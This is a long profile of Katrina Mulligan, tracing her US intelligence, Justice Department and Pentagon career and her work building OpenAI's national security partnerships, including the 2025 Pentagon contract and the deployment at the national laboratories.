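# Katrina Mulligan: a career from US national security posts to OpenAI

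## Education, Obama's campaigns, and posts in intelligence and justice

Katrina Mulligan is an American lawyer and former national security official who joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in early 2024 as its first national security hire. Before that she worked on two of Barack Obama's campaigns and held posts in US intelligence, the White House, the Justice Department and the Pentagon. She later helped negotiate OpenAI's deal to supply AI models to the Pentagon and defended it in public. Much of the argument over the deal concerned how far to trust the institutions where she had spent most of her career.

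Almost everything on record about her early career comes from short biographies on the websites of employers, publishers and event hosts. Several share whole sentences, which suggests a common text that she or an employer supplied, so their agreement is weak evidence that the details are correct.

### Education and two campaigns

Mulligan earned a bachelor's degree in law, letters and society from the University of Chicago, according to her author page on Just Security, a website about national security law. The major is a liberal arts course on law as a social institution and does not qualify graduates to practice law.

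Her first political job was with Obama's 2004 US Senate campaign in Illinois, but sources differ on her role. The Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank that later employed her, said she had started out as the campaign's deputy finance director, a fundraising post. Just Security has the same line. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025) at Oxford, where she gave a talk, says instead that she was Obama's paralegal and first hire for the campaign, and that her first task was to buy the domain name barackobama.com. The Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* gives that account in almost identical wording. Neither version explains the job title in the other, and it is unclear whether, as a paralegal, she assisted Obama in his legal practice or did legal work for the campaign.

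She then attended the UCLA School of Law, graduating in 2007. According to the school's interview *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), she started there directly after the Senate campaign, an experience she credits with shaping her time as a student. But an American law degree normally takes three years, so a 2007 graduate would have begun in autumn 2004, some weeks before Obama won the seat.

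Her mentor at the school was Jack Beard, a lecturer in national security and international law. With his encouragement, she spent a semester as an extern in Amman, Jordan, with the American Bar Association's Rule of Law program, which helps other countries build courts and legal institutions. Mulligan supported its human rights programs for Iraq, which was then at war. The school says the externship was the first of its kind and led her to choose public service. She also told the interviewer that she uses her legal training every day at OpenAI.

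After law school she went back to work for Obama. The Center for American Progress says she managed the traveling press corps on his 2008 presidential campaign, while *Katrina Mulligan on AI, security, and the race to the future*, a report on her Oxford talk in the student newspaper Cherwell, credits her with launching it. A traveling press corps consists of the reporters, photographers and camera crews who follow a candidate from stop to stop, often on a plane the campaign charters. CBS News reported that during the primary contest with Hillary Clinton, Obama's plane was a Boeing 757 with 190 seats, not all of them full, and Clinton's was a Boeing 717 with 88. News organizations paid a good part of the cost.

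By the general election, several kinds of staff did this work. *Key People-Sen. Barack Obama (D-IL)*, a directory of the campaign's staff, lists Jen Psaki as traveling press secretary in the communications department. It separately lists "press wranglers", who get reporters onto buses and into events on time, under scheduling and advance, a department with roughly 70 full-time advance staff. "Managing" the press corps could mean either acting as a spokesperson or handling logistics, which are quite different jobs.

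Mulligan also practiced law in Washington at DLA Piper, a large international firm, where she worked on civil litigation and regulatory matters. Judging by the dates, she worked for both the firm and the campaign within about two years, from 2007 to 2009.

### Posts in the intelligence agencies

Mulligan entered the federal civil service in 2009, the year Obama took office. Her first posts seem to have been at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Lawfare's author page, *Katrina Mulligan*, lists first among her government employers. Congress created the office after inquiries into the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that agencies such as the CIA and the FBI had failed to share information. ODNI describes its core mission as harmonizing the work of the country's intelligence agencies, which now number 18. In practice, it sets priorities, oversees budgets and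 decides which agency does what.

The Center for American Progress names three jobs she held there, without dates or descriptions. The first, associate director for strategic communications initiatives, points to work on how the office presented itself. The second, special adviser for detainee affairs, put her in a field near the top of Obama's early agenda. In January 2009 he had ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison within a year and a review of every prisoner's case, in which the director of national intelligence took part. (The prison stayed open.)

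Her third title was chief of the mission management group. "Mission management" is a formal term in the intelligence agencies for putting one official in charge of a subject across all of them. For example, ODNI has a national intelligence manager for cyber threats, whose center looks for ways to coordinate the agencies' collection and analysis and to match funding to national priorities. It is unclear which subject or subjects Mulligan's group covered.

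Just Security lists a fourth post, assistant to the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, the part of ODNI that pools what the agencies know about terrorist threats. According to ODNI, the center's director answers to the head of national intelligence on intelligence matters and directly to the president on strategic planning for counterterrorism operations. Mulligan was the director's assistant during two crises, and would have been close to the flow of information in both. In September 2012, militants attacked the US diplomatic compound in Benghazi, Libya, and killed four Americans, including the ambassador. In April 2013, two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon. Both attacks led to long political disputes over what the agencies had known beforehand. There is no public account of what Mulligan did in either response. She and Matthew Olsen, the director she worked for, evidently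 remained colleagues, since they published an article together at Just Security in May 2020.

### The Snowden disclosures

Within weeks of the Boston bombing, the intelligence agencies faced another crisis when the Guardian began publishing leaked information about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The first report appeared on June 5, 2013, and on June 9 the newspaper identified its source as Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Both dates appear in The Cairo Review's *United States National Security Agency*, a collection of official statements on the leaks.

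The document that caused the most trouble in the United States was about telephone records. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, it showed that the government had obtained a court order to collect the calling records of millions of Americans from Verizon and other companies. Such records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The timing made matters worse because James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had already denied such collection. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans, and Clapper replied, "No sir, not wittingly."

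The administration's defense was mainly legal. In a June 6 statement, reprinted in The Cairo Review, Clapper put the agencies' duty to work within the law first. At a congressional hearing later that month, an official explained that a statute let the government obtain business records relevant to an ongoing terrorism investigation, and that a phone company's calling records are business records. The government had then told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, that every American's records met the relevance standard.

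The argument depended on that last step. If every record in the country is relevant, the word "relevant" no longer excludes anything. Representative James Sensenbrenner, a Republican who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House in 2001, said the reading made "a mockery of the legal standard."

Many officials also defended the secrecy on practical grounds. According to Understanding AI, they believed that an open debate in Congress about a new program would have warned terrorists that it existed, and that secret approval by the court, together with briefings for congressional leaders, was a reasonable compromise. But voters cannot object to a program they have never heard of. Human Rights Watch (2013) made a similar complaint less than two weeks after the first reports, saying that the government was entitled to protect sensitive information but that the public had learned how far the surveillance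 went only through leaks. As the disclosures continued, the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, cited a count of some 1,300 pages of classified records that news organizations had published. In January 2014 Obama announced limits on searches of the telephone records, and in 2015 Congress ended their bulk collection.

From 2013 to 2014, Mulligan was director for disclosures response on the White House's National Security Council (NSC) staff, which coordinates foreign, defense and intelligence policy for the president. Directors on that staff rank below senior directors and the national security adviser. The Center for American Progress describes her job as developing "messaging, strategy, and policy" in response to leaks of classified information. This included what the government said about the leaks and what it changed because of them, but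 not running the surveillance programs. The telephone program was already years old by then.

Accounts of her role differ, and their wording has grown stronger over time. The think tank was using "developed" by 2020. *A Road Less Traveled* (2023), the Reiss Center on Law and Security's page for a careers talk at New York University, says she "facilitated" the government's response. By the time of her Oxford talk, the Blavatnik School of Government said she "managed" it and named Snowden, which the two earlier texts had not done. Her LinkedIn page, as quoted by Understanding AI, says she led "the media and public policy response". These may all be fair descriptions of one job, but facilitating a response that involved the NSA, ODNI, the Justice Department and the White House press office means coordinating it, while leading it is a larger role. No colleague's account is available to settle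 the question, though the more modest description fits her rank better.

Officials' debate over whether to release an email by Snowden shows the kind of decision such messaging involved, although her biographies do not mention it and it may have happened after she left the post. Snowden maintained that he had raised concerns inside the NSA before he leaked anything. The agency's staff searched and found a single relevant email, from April 2013. VICE News later reported that Rajesh De, the NSA's general counsel, wanted to publish it because he thought it was enough to put Snowden's credibility in question. Robert Litt, his counterpart at ODNI, wrote to De, the NSC spokesperson and others that he was "not sure that releasing the email will necessarily prove him a liar".

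The NSA released the email in May 2014. According to Mother Jones' *NSA Fires Back at Snowden* (2014), Snowden had referred to a training session and asked whether a president's executive orders override federal statutes, and whether Defense Department or ODNI regulations take precedence. Three days later he was told that executive orders cannot override a statute, that the two sets of regulations have similar standing, and that he was welcome to call. The email contained no complaint about any surveillance program, which helped the agency. It also showed a contractor asking about the limits of executive power two months before the leaks, so Litt's caution looks sound.

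Nothing in this record shows what Mulligan thought of the telephone program. Critics of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement have since taken her White House job as a sign that she is inclined to believe security officials' assurances, but they infer this from the job itself, not from anything she said or did in it.

### The Justice Department

Mulligan moved from the NSC staff to the National Security Division of the Justice Department, where she was an attorney adviser and director for preparedness and response. The division handles terrorism and espionage cases, and its lawyers also bring the government's requests to the surveillance court that had approved the collection of telephone records. Her own role, according to the Center for American Progress, was to give legal and policy advice on national security questions and to represent the department on a wide range of NSC policy committees, where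 departments try to agree on a position before a question goes to cabinet members and the president. She had previously worked on the White House side of that process.

Kelly Magsamen, the think tank's vice president for national security, gave the best guide to Mulligan's work there when she hired her. Magsamen cited experience in foreign influence and election interference, immigration and watchlisting (deciding whom to put on the lists the government uses to screen for suspected terrorists), and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons work fits the "preparedness and response" in her title, which in government usage means planning for attacks and other emergencies. The Reiss Center on Law and Security also says she received several civilian service awards from the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department.

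Later hosts have overstated Mulligan's time in government. The Aspen Security Forum credits her with "over 15 years in senior roles" there, and UCLA School of Law with nearly 20 years. She entered the civil service in 2009 and moved to OpenAI about 15 years later, in early 2024, but she spent part of that time outside government, at the think tank she joined when she left the Justice Department.

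## The Center for American Progress and the Pentagon

Mulligan went directly from the Justice Department to the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff to Bill Clinton, founded it in 2003, and its staff often move into Democratic administrations. During Donald Trump's first term, the organization openly opposed him, and the articles Mulligan wrote for it reflected that opposition.

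Mulligan joined the Center for American Progress as managing director for national security and international policy, and was in the job by December 2018. Two years later she was also "performing the duties of the vice president", according to Lawfare. She was acting vice president by April 2021, when the center's *CAP and the McCain Institute Present a National Blueprint* quoted her. By then Kelly Magsamen, the vice president who had hired her, had become chief of staff to the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin.

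### The vetting center

In February 2018 Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to lead a new National Vetting Center. The White House said it would help agencies coordinate what they knew about dangerous people trying to enter the country. The center opened that December and began by vetting travelers, mostly European, who can visit without a visa. Mulligan responded the same week with *Trump’s New Vetting Center Just Opened. Will It Make Us Safer?* (2018), an article for the military news site Defense One.

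Mulligan had worked on watchlisting at the Justice Department. She wrote that existing systems, such as the FBI's Terrorist Screening Database, generally worked for finding people with terrorist ties but could not flag foreign spies or members of organized crime. She thought that gap was worth closing, but she objected that a center with a broad mandate and no clear limits could become a costly bureaucracy that put innocent people under surveillance.

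Most of the article consists of questions she wanted DHS to answer. She asked whether the center could collect information about Americans, since Trump's memorandum referred to "individuals" without defining the term, and whether the government would compile a dossier "every time an American hops on a flight home for the holidays". Matching so many records would inevitably produce mistaken identities, so people needed a way to see and correct their data. A combined database would attract foreign hackers, who had already broken into other federal systems. She also asked whether algorithms would single people out by inferring things about them that nobody could prove.

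Her last point was about cost, including the risk of duplicating the National Targeting Center. She described the center as part of the FBI, but it belongs to Customs and Border Protection, a DHS agency, so the overlap would have been within one department.

Mulligan wanted a narrow mission and a chance for privacy groups to comment before the government expanded it. The center had an oversight board of career officials, but the public had seen only its charter. She called the board a good start and asked for its activities and decisions to be made public.

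### Who controls intelligence

In the summer of 2019 Trump announced that Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, was leaving. Trump chose John Ratcliffe, a Republican congressman from Texas, to replace Coats, but dropped him within days. In *Trump’s DNI Pick Would Brief Dem Nominee Ahead of 2020* (2019), an article for Just Security, Mulligan pointed out a duty of the job that few people had noticed: the next director would probably control the classified briefings that Trump's opponent received before the 2020 election.

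Presidential candidates have received such briefings since 1952, when Harry Truman had the CIA brief both nominees. The director has wide discretion over what they hear. Mulligan wrote that she had seen the system firsthand in 2012, when Obama ordered that briefings for his opponent, Mitt Romney, stay confidential, so that nobody at the White House would learn even what Romney had asked. She doubted that a Trump loyalist would follow such a rule or tell the Democratic nominee about a foreign plot to help Trump.

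She wanted senators to make this question central to the confirmation hearings and to reject any nominee who lacked the necessary integrity. But she also saw that Trump could avoid the hearings by firing Coats's deputy, Sue Gordon, and appointing an acting director without a Senate vote. Gordon resigned that month, and by the following spring the acting director was Richard Grenell, whom Mulligan considered an inexperienced loyalist.

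Trump then nominated Ratcliffe again, and in May 2020 the Senate confirmed him on a party-line vote. Mulligan and Matthew Olsen, her former boss at the National Counterterrorism Center, responded in *Leading the Intelligence Community Will Be a Test for Ratcliffe* (2020), which called him "the least qualified" director in the position's short history. When Trump first chose him, he had served on the House Intelligence Committee for only a few months, and they said he had badly misrepresented his experience. He had also promoted a theory that a "secret society" in the Justice Department and the FBI had worked to stop Trump's election.

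They argued that because much of what secret agencies do is hidden, the legitimacy of that work depends on analysis free of politics. They wanted Ratcliffe to let his staff brief the Democratic nominee fully on foreign interference, even if the interference favored Trump, and to resist any attempt by the president to use "cherry-picked" intelligence. They also wanted him to set up new oversight mechanisms and recruit people who understood threats such as cyberattacks and pandemics.

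The warning about selective intelligence proved correct. In September 2020, on the day of the first presidential debate, Ratcliffe released a Russian intelligence claim that Hillary Clinton had approved a plan to tie Trump to Russia. He conceded that US agencies did not know whether the claim was accurate.

Mulligan's remedies in the two articles were weaker than her account of the problems. Candidate briefings are a custom, and Obama's confidentiality rule was only one president's instruction, but neither article proposed a law to protect the briefings. Mulligan also relied on senators to pick an honest director, and a Senate that Trump's party controlled confirmed the man she had warned about.

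### Domestic extremism

Mulligan was more specific about limits when she wrote about the government's domestic powers. In September 2019, weeks after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, she testified before two House subcommittees. In her prepared statement, *Confronting Violent White Supremacy* (2019), she argued that the movement behind such attacks had become international. The man who attacked mosques in New Zealand that year had credited killers in Norway and Charleston, South Carolina, and a gunman at a California synagogue then cited the New Zealand attacks. State and local police investigate most hate crimes, but they cannot see intelligence on violent groups overseas or work with foreign governments.

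She therefore wanted the intelligence agencies to give the threat a higher priority, the National Counterterrorism Center to look into foreign links, and the FBI to assign more analysts. She also asked the counterterrorism center for an unclassified report on what turns extremists violent, including the effect of politicians' rhetoric.

She told the subcommittees that the government could do all this with the powers it already had. She was not asking for more surveillance of Americans, whose views might be protected speech even if offensive. She thought that counterterrorism policy since 2001 had made the country safer, but that prejudice had shaped some of it and some programs had harmed the communities they were supposed to protect.

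The two halves of this position are hard to combine. If more FBI analysts gather intelligence on white supremacists, the bureau will probably learn more about Americans, with or without new legal powers. Mulligan used foreign connections as the dividing line, and left violence that was purely domestic and had no global ideology to ordinary law enforcement. But when a movement spreads online, a foreign connection can be as slight as a manifesto someone has read, so the national security agencies could still be involved in many cases.

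She returned to the subject after Trump left office. In *A National Policy Blueprint To End White Supremacist Violence*, Mulligan, Steele and colleagues (2021) drew on the views of more than 150 community leaders and experts. They avoided the most disputed proposal, a new federal crime of domestic terrorism, and looked for measures that both parties could accept. One was a public review of earlier counterterrorism programs, including the harm they had done, with the participation of the communities they had targeted. A tougher measure was for the government to treat ties to white supremacist extremism or private militias as seriously as ties to foreign extremism when deciding on security clearances.

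### Reforming Homeland Security

Mulligan's most ambitious project at the think tank was about DHS. Her coauthor was Carrie Cordero, another former lawyer for the Justice Department and ODNI. In 2020 the department had sent officers to protests in Portland, Oregon, and its intelligence office had reportedly compiled files on journalists covering them. Some critics wanted to abolish the department. In *Modernizing the Department of Homeland Security*, Cordero and Mulligan (2020) argued for reforming it instead, partly because they thought nothing more drastic was politically feasible. They wanted President-elect Joe Biden to restrict the use of Border Patrol officers inside the country for work unrelated to the border. They also suggested replacing some political appointees with career officials.

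The Center for American Progress published a longer report, *Redefining Homeland Security*, in June 2021. It has eight authors, but *Securing the Homeland* (Warrick 2021), testimony by an Atlantic Council fellow who had run a rival study, credits Mulligan with leading the work. *Redefining Homeland Security* argued that presidents could misuse DHS more easily than the Justice Department or the FBI, which were much older and had clearer legal powers and habits of independence built up through decades of oversight. DHS, founded in 2003, lacked both. About 90 congressional committees and subcommittees shared responsibility for it, and each saw only a small part.

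The report also gave evidence for the concern about data that she had raised in 2018. DHS was now keeping people's social media handles and search results in its immigration records, including those of some Americans. It had also built a central database that combined immigration and law enforcement records with publicly available data. DHS investigators could use the database even though they did not belong to an intelligence agency.

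Mulligan and her coauthors proposed a DHS built around "safety and services", with more attention to disaster relief and cybersecurity and less to policing. Immigration and Customs Enforcement would leave DHS, and its investigators would most naturally go to the FBI. The department's civil rights officer would become an assistant secretary. A bolder option would make DHS the lead federal agency for protecting Americans' personal information. In her July testimony, *Securing the Homeland*, Mulligan (2021) told a House committee that three think tanks with different plans for DHS agreed that its law enforcement needed "more oversight—and restraint".

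Much of this plan depends on the Justice Department and the FBI being as restrained as the authors believed. They acknowledged that J. Edgar Hoover's FBI and the Trump years had tested that restraint, but thought long-established norms had helped both institutions withstand the pressure. The telephone records program is a harder case for them, since the government's broad reading of "relevant" did not depend on a president using the Justice Department for partisan ends. Such norms may protect an agency from political interference without stopping it from reading the law too broadly.

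The paper did not always call for less government power. It said DHS could take the lead against disinformation inside the United States. This would require "new interpretations" of current legal constraints, it said, along with stronger civil rights safeguards. When DHS set up a Disinformation Governance Board in 2022, critics called it a threat to free speech, and the department closed it within months.

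### Two posts at the Pentagon

Mulligan was still at the Center for American Progress in mid-July 2021 and joined OpenAI in early 2024, so she held both of her Pentagon jobs within about two and a half years. An event biography from Sunnylands, a California conference center, gives the order of the jobs but not their dates. She started as principal deputy assistant secretary of defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict, and then became chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth.

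Special operations forces, such as the Army's Green Berets and the Navy's SEALs, carry out raids and hostage rescues and train foreign troops. "Low-intensity conflict" is an older term for fighting that falls short of conventional war. According to the Department of War's *Assistant Secretary of War for Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict*, which uses the office's current name, the assistant secretary controls how these forces organize, train and equip themselves. On such administrative matters, the office is above US Special Operations Command in the chain of command and provides civilian oversight. Orders for missions instead go from the president and the defense secretary to military commanders.

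Mulligan was principal deputy to Christopher Maier, the assistant secretary from 2021 to 2025. Maier also led Pentagon policy on counterterrorism, counternarcotics and information operations, according to CSIS's *Christopher Maier*. NDIA's *Dr. Sandra Hobson*, a biography of a later principal deputy, describes the job as advising and assisting the assistant secretary on the readiness and use of the forces, their money and equipment, and civilian staff. The deputy may also have to run the office. Theresa Whelan, principal deputy from 2015 to 2017, was also acting assistant secretary for a time, according to a Department of War biography. Mulligan had left by late October 2023, when NDIA's *Elizabeth Phu* (2023) listed Phu in the job.

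Mulligan next served as chief of staff to the secretary of the Army, a civilian. Such an aide typically runs the secretary's office, decides which papers and people reach the secretary, and checks that officials carry out decisions. The similarly titled chief of staff of the Army is a four-star general, the service's highest-ranking officer, who serves under the secretary. The secretary is responsible for everything to do with the Army, according to the U.S. Army's *Hon. Christine Wormuth*. As secretary, Wormuth oversaw a $185 billion budget, nearly a million soldiers and more than 330,000 civilian employees, according to the Atlantic Council's *Christine E. Wormuth* (2025).

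Mulligan had called for tighter civilian oversight while at the think tank, and the special operations post made her partly responsible for overseeing forces that often operate in secret. But no decision in either job is publicly credited to her, so it is hard to tell how she applied her own standards. Wormuth stayed in office until January 2025, about a year after Mulligan left for OpenAI.

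## Building and promoting OpenAI's national security partnerships, 2024 to early 2026

Mulligan joined OpenAI in February 2024, according to *Open AI's Pitch to Trump* (Biddle, 2025), an article for the news site The Intercept. That fits what she said at a conference panel on July 17, 2025, that she had started about a year and a half earlier, according to the transcript, *Cracking the Code* (Aspen Security Forum, 2025). ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, reported on her talk at a conference of The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. That report has her joining when ChatGPT was barely six months old, which would be about June 2023. But its chronology is unreliable, because it treats the arrival of GPT-4 as a later event, and OpenAI released that model in March 2023.

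Long after the move, she gave two reasons for it. She told UCLA School of Law that she had become convinced AI companies, not governments, would make the decade's most important national security decisions, and that she knew how hard it was to get the government to act without an emergency. In her Oxford talk in October 2025, according to Cherwell, she said years of public service had taught her that smart, well-intentioned people do not always make the right decisions. This is a weaker reason for leaving government, since it also applies to people at AI companies.

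Her title varied. An early biography on the Sunnylands website says she led "national security policy and partnerships". In June 2025, FedScoop's *Inside OpenAI’s growing business with the federal government* used that title, The Washington Times (2025) called her head of federal partnerships, and Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025) called her the national security head of OpenAI for Government, the company's program for public bodies. By October she was head of national security partnerships, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Most of these titles seem to describe the same job, but policy did become a separate post. By April 2026 Sasha Baker, a former acting under secretary of defense, was head of national security policy, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’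 in AI* (2026).

### New rules on military use

OpenAI had loosened its rules shortly before Mulligan arrived. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the second example had disappeared in a rewrite of the page. Customers still could not use the models to harm people or to "develop or use weapons". (The Washington Times later wrote that OpenAI had dropped its ban on weapons development too, but that ban survived.)

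OpenAI first said it wanted rules that were clearer and easier to remember. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson later told Verdict, a technology news site, that it was unclear whether the old wording allowed such work. That is a fair reason to permit defensive cybersecurity, but OpenAI could have done so with a narrow exception. It removed the general ban instead, and its spokesperson would not tell The Intercept whether the remaining rule against harm covered all military use.

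Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the policy's new wording left room to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons. She thought this distinction was disingenuous because weapons depend on the command systems around them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected to the new policy's emphasis on flexibility and compliance with the law, because much of what armies do is lawful but still dangerous. Later contracts confirmed Suchman's reading of the policy.

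No source connects Mulligan with the rewrite, which took effect before she joined. OpenAI may well have hired her to pursue work that the rewrite allowed. In June 2024 Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, joined the company's board. By October, OpenAI had formed a partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy technology quickly, and was seeking military work that it had forbidden a year earlier, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024). Defense and intelligence agencies could also use its GPT-4 model through a partnership between Microsoft and the data company Palantir.

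OpenAI explained its new position in *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* (OpenAI, 2024), published on October 24, 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on the same subject. The company said that democracies should lead the development of AI and that the technology could help protect people and deter adversaries. It said democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability would guide its choice of partners. It gave mild examples of possible work, such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm.

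These values are too general to exclude much, so the review process mattered more. OpenAI's product policy and national security teams would assess each proposed use, and the statement mentions no outside reviewer. The company had developed this framework "over the past several months", when Mulligan was leading its national security work, and she later listed designing guardrails among her daily tasks. She probably helped write it, although the statement names no individuals. Her job at the time covered both policy and partnerships, so she was responsible for winning government partners while her team helped judge whether those partners' projects were acceptable.

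In December 2024, the defense company Anduril announced a partnership with OpenAI to protect US and allied forces from drones. A system for stopping drones is hard to reconcile with a rule against developing weapons, unless defensive systems do not count as weapons. There is no public account of Mulligan's part in the deal.

### The national laboratories

Her role is clearer in OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories, government research centers whose work includes looking after the country's nuclear weapons. Los Alamos announced in January 2025 that it would use OpenAI's models for national security research, and OpenAI later named Lawrence Livermore and Sandia as partners too. In June 2025, Mulligan told a Washington conference that the laboratories were one of her four projects. The others concerned the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the industrial base. She gave few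 details about the Pentagon and intelligence work.

OpenAI normally keeps a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, on infrastructure the company controls, and customers send their questions there. Classified data cannot be sent that way, so the company installed a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Felipe Millon, who works on OpenAI's government business, told MeriTalk, a government technology site, that this was OpenAI's first deployment outside its own cloud and that the laboratory could now run the models on some of the nation's most sensitive data. This protects the government's secrets but presumably makes it harder for OpenAI to monitor the model.

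Mulligan said at the Cipher Brief conference that OpenAI had deliberately started its national security partnerships with the laboratories because they were ready and "understood what was coming". At Aspen she called the laboratory partnership the company's first with the federal government. OpenAI's October 2024 statement contradicts this by describing existing work with DARPA and with the US Agency for International Development, which used ChatGPT to reduce paperwork.

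### OpenAI for Government and the Pentagon contract

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI grouped its public-sector work under the name OpenAI for Government. According to *Introducing OpenAI for Government* (OpenAI, 2025), the program would include the company's existing projects with the laboratories, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Treasury and the Air Force's research laboratory. The program offered agencies secure versions of ChatGPT and, on a limited basis, custom models for national security. FedScoop called Mulligan "a key driver" of the company's federal business.

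The program's first new partnership was a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's announcement described administrative operations: health care for service members and their families, data on military programs and purchases, and defense against cyberattacks. It did not make clear that the contract also covered warfighting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) said the company would build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". An OpenAI official said the company's ban on developing or using weapons still applied, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The ban and the warfighting work can be compatible, because warfighting also includes planning, intelligence and supply.

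The sum was also less certain than it sounded, because the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at the start, about 1% of the total. Breaking Defense saw the short schedule, with completion due in July 2026, as a sign that the contract was firmer than many large Pentagon technology contracts, which spread their money over years of optional work. However, HigherGov, which compiles contract data, lists the agreement as lasting two years and worth up to $1,999,999. Unless that record is incomplete, OpenAI had won a small pilot project with a much higher maximum value.

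Mulligan promoted the contract publicly, calling it a "major milestone" in a statement and praising its open-ended form at Aspen. The Pentagon usually decides in private what it needs and then asks companies to supply it. This time, she said, officials had admitted that they did not know what AI should do for them and had asked the companies to help work it out. She thought the companies had "a better insight" into this than the department. Her argument makes sense for a new technology that few officials have used, but the arrangement also lets suppliers help define the demand for their own products. In 2018 she had objected to the National Vetting Center's broad mandate. A prototype contract carries less risk than that mandate, but she did not say at Aspen who would set the contract's limits.

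Biddle's article offers a less flattering explanation for the partnerships. An unnamed OpenAI source recalled worried discussions, some with Mulligan, about whether the government might nationalize the company, and speculated that closeness to the government was one way to prevent this. The publication that ran the article was suing OpenAI over copyright, and the article does not report what Mulligan said in those discussions.

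### Government's seat at the table

Mulligan spent much of 2025 speaking to officials, executives and students, making much the same case each time. One of her main claims, which she made to the Aspen audience, was that no technology of such consequence had ever before been developed in the United States "exclusively by the private sector". She said government had played a role in the development of electricity, GPS, the internet and the gene-editing method CRISPR. She made the same point at the Cipher Brief conference, and in the UCLA interview of March 2026 she said that AI was developing "with no direct government involvement".

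Her claim is historically wrong in two ways. First, public money paid for much of the research behind today's AI. DARPA funded the early AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford from the 1960s, and Canadian public funds supported work on neural networks when few companies were interested. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution (2025), the scholars Elizabeth Economy and Amy Zegart described heavy investment in long-term basic science as America's historical model of innovation. Second, private inventors and investors built the first American power stations in the 1880s with little federal help.

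A narrower version of the claim is accurate. Companies built the leading language models largely with private money, and no agency directed the work as the government had directed the Manhattan Project. Mulligan's practical conclusion, that officials should be able to "see under the hood" of the most advanced models before their release, depends only on this version. She said officials got such access only occasionally, when people like her or Tarun Chhabra, her counterpart at rival company Anthropic, decided that the national security agencies ought to hear about something. The change of administration had made matters worse because the companies had to start these conversations again with new officials.

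Her description is a good argument for a legal duty to give the government access, but she spoke instead of a new kind of public-private partnership. As with the candidate briefings, she relied on good practice rather than law. When an audience member asked who decides the values built into AI models, she replied that the companies do and that there was no real regulation or oversight of how. OpenAI's answer was to publish its "model spec", a document setting out how its models should behave, so that the public could debate it.

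### Trust and adoption

The problem she raised most often was slow adoption. At Aspen she cited a study by the public relations firm Edelman. She said it found that trust in AI was in the 30s (percent) in the United States, Britain and other Western countries, and in the 70s in China and "the rest of the developing world". She concluded that democracies could be first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and still lose because their citizens were afraid to use it. She repeated this in the UCLA interview and called trust the biggest issue "by far".

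Edelman's 2025 figures, 32% for the United States and 72% for China, support a comparison between those two countries but not a claim about the whole developing world, since the firm's main trust survey covers only 28 countries. The survey is also conducted online, and internet users in poorer countries are more likely to be educated and live in cities.

The claim that public trust leads to government adoption is weaker. Whether an Army office uses AI depends mostly on its commanders, budget and security rules. Mulligan herself said that officials took the technology seriously once they understood it, and that the Pentagon did not yet offer it at every workstation. Public distrust may also be reasonable if people fear errors or surveillance, in which case more use will not remove it. She partly allowed for this when she told UCLA that the government had to build trust that AI could be used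 safely, as well as trust in the technology itself.

Her remedy was practice. "You don't get fit by reading about working out," she said at Aspen, and she used nearly the same line at Oxford. She expected the best ideas to come from soldiers and intelligence officers rather than AI companies, which seems inconsistent with her remark about the companies' better insight. Later in 2025 she emphasized redesigning whole processes more, telling the Cipher Brief conference that each agency should find the three to five processes that define its mission and rebuild them around AI.

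She wanted this to begin far from the battlefield. At Aspen she suggested the military health system and research on traumatic brain injury, and agreed that AI could help the Pentagon pass a financial audit, which it has never done. According to a summary of one of her talks by the AI Accelerator Institute, which runs industry events, she also said AI could save 500 hours of work on each of 250,000 Army contracts a year, or 125 million hours in total. About 60,000 people work that many hours in a year, equal to nearly a fifth of the Army's civilian workforce. The figure is hard to believe unless it includes much work outside the contracting offices.

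### War games, surveillance and weapons

When asked at Aspen how AI might be used on the battlefield, Mulligan said nobody knew yet and added, "I would advise that we not start there". She said the models needed more testing before anyone relied on them where the stakes were high. Her answer was more cautious than the Pentagon's notice a month earlier, which included warfighting in the scope of OpenAI's contract.

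Emma Belcher, the president of Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, welcomed the caution and asked about recent studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often. Mulligan replied that she did not know the studies, and said that a war game OpenAI had hosted at Aspen before the conference "didn't lead to that outcome". The government has to certify every year that its nuclear weapons still work, and she hoped that OpenAI's models would help scientists at the national laboratories do so without test explosions.

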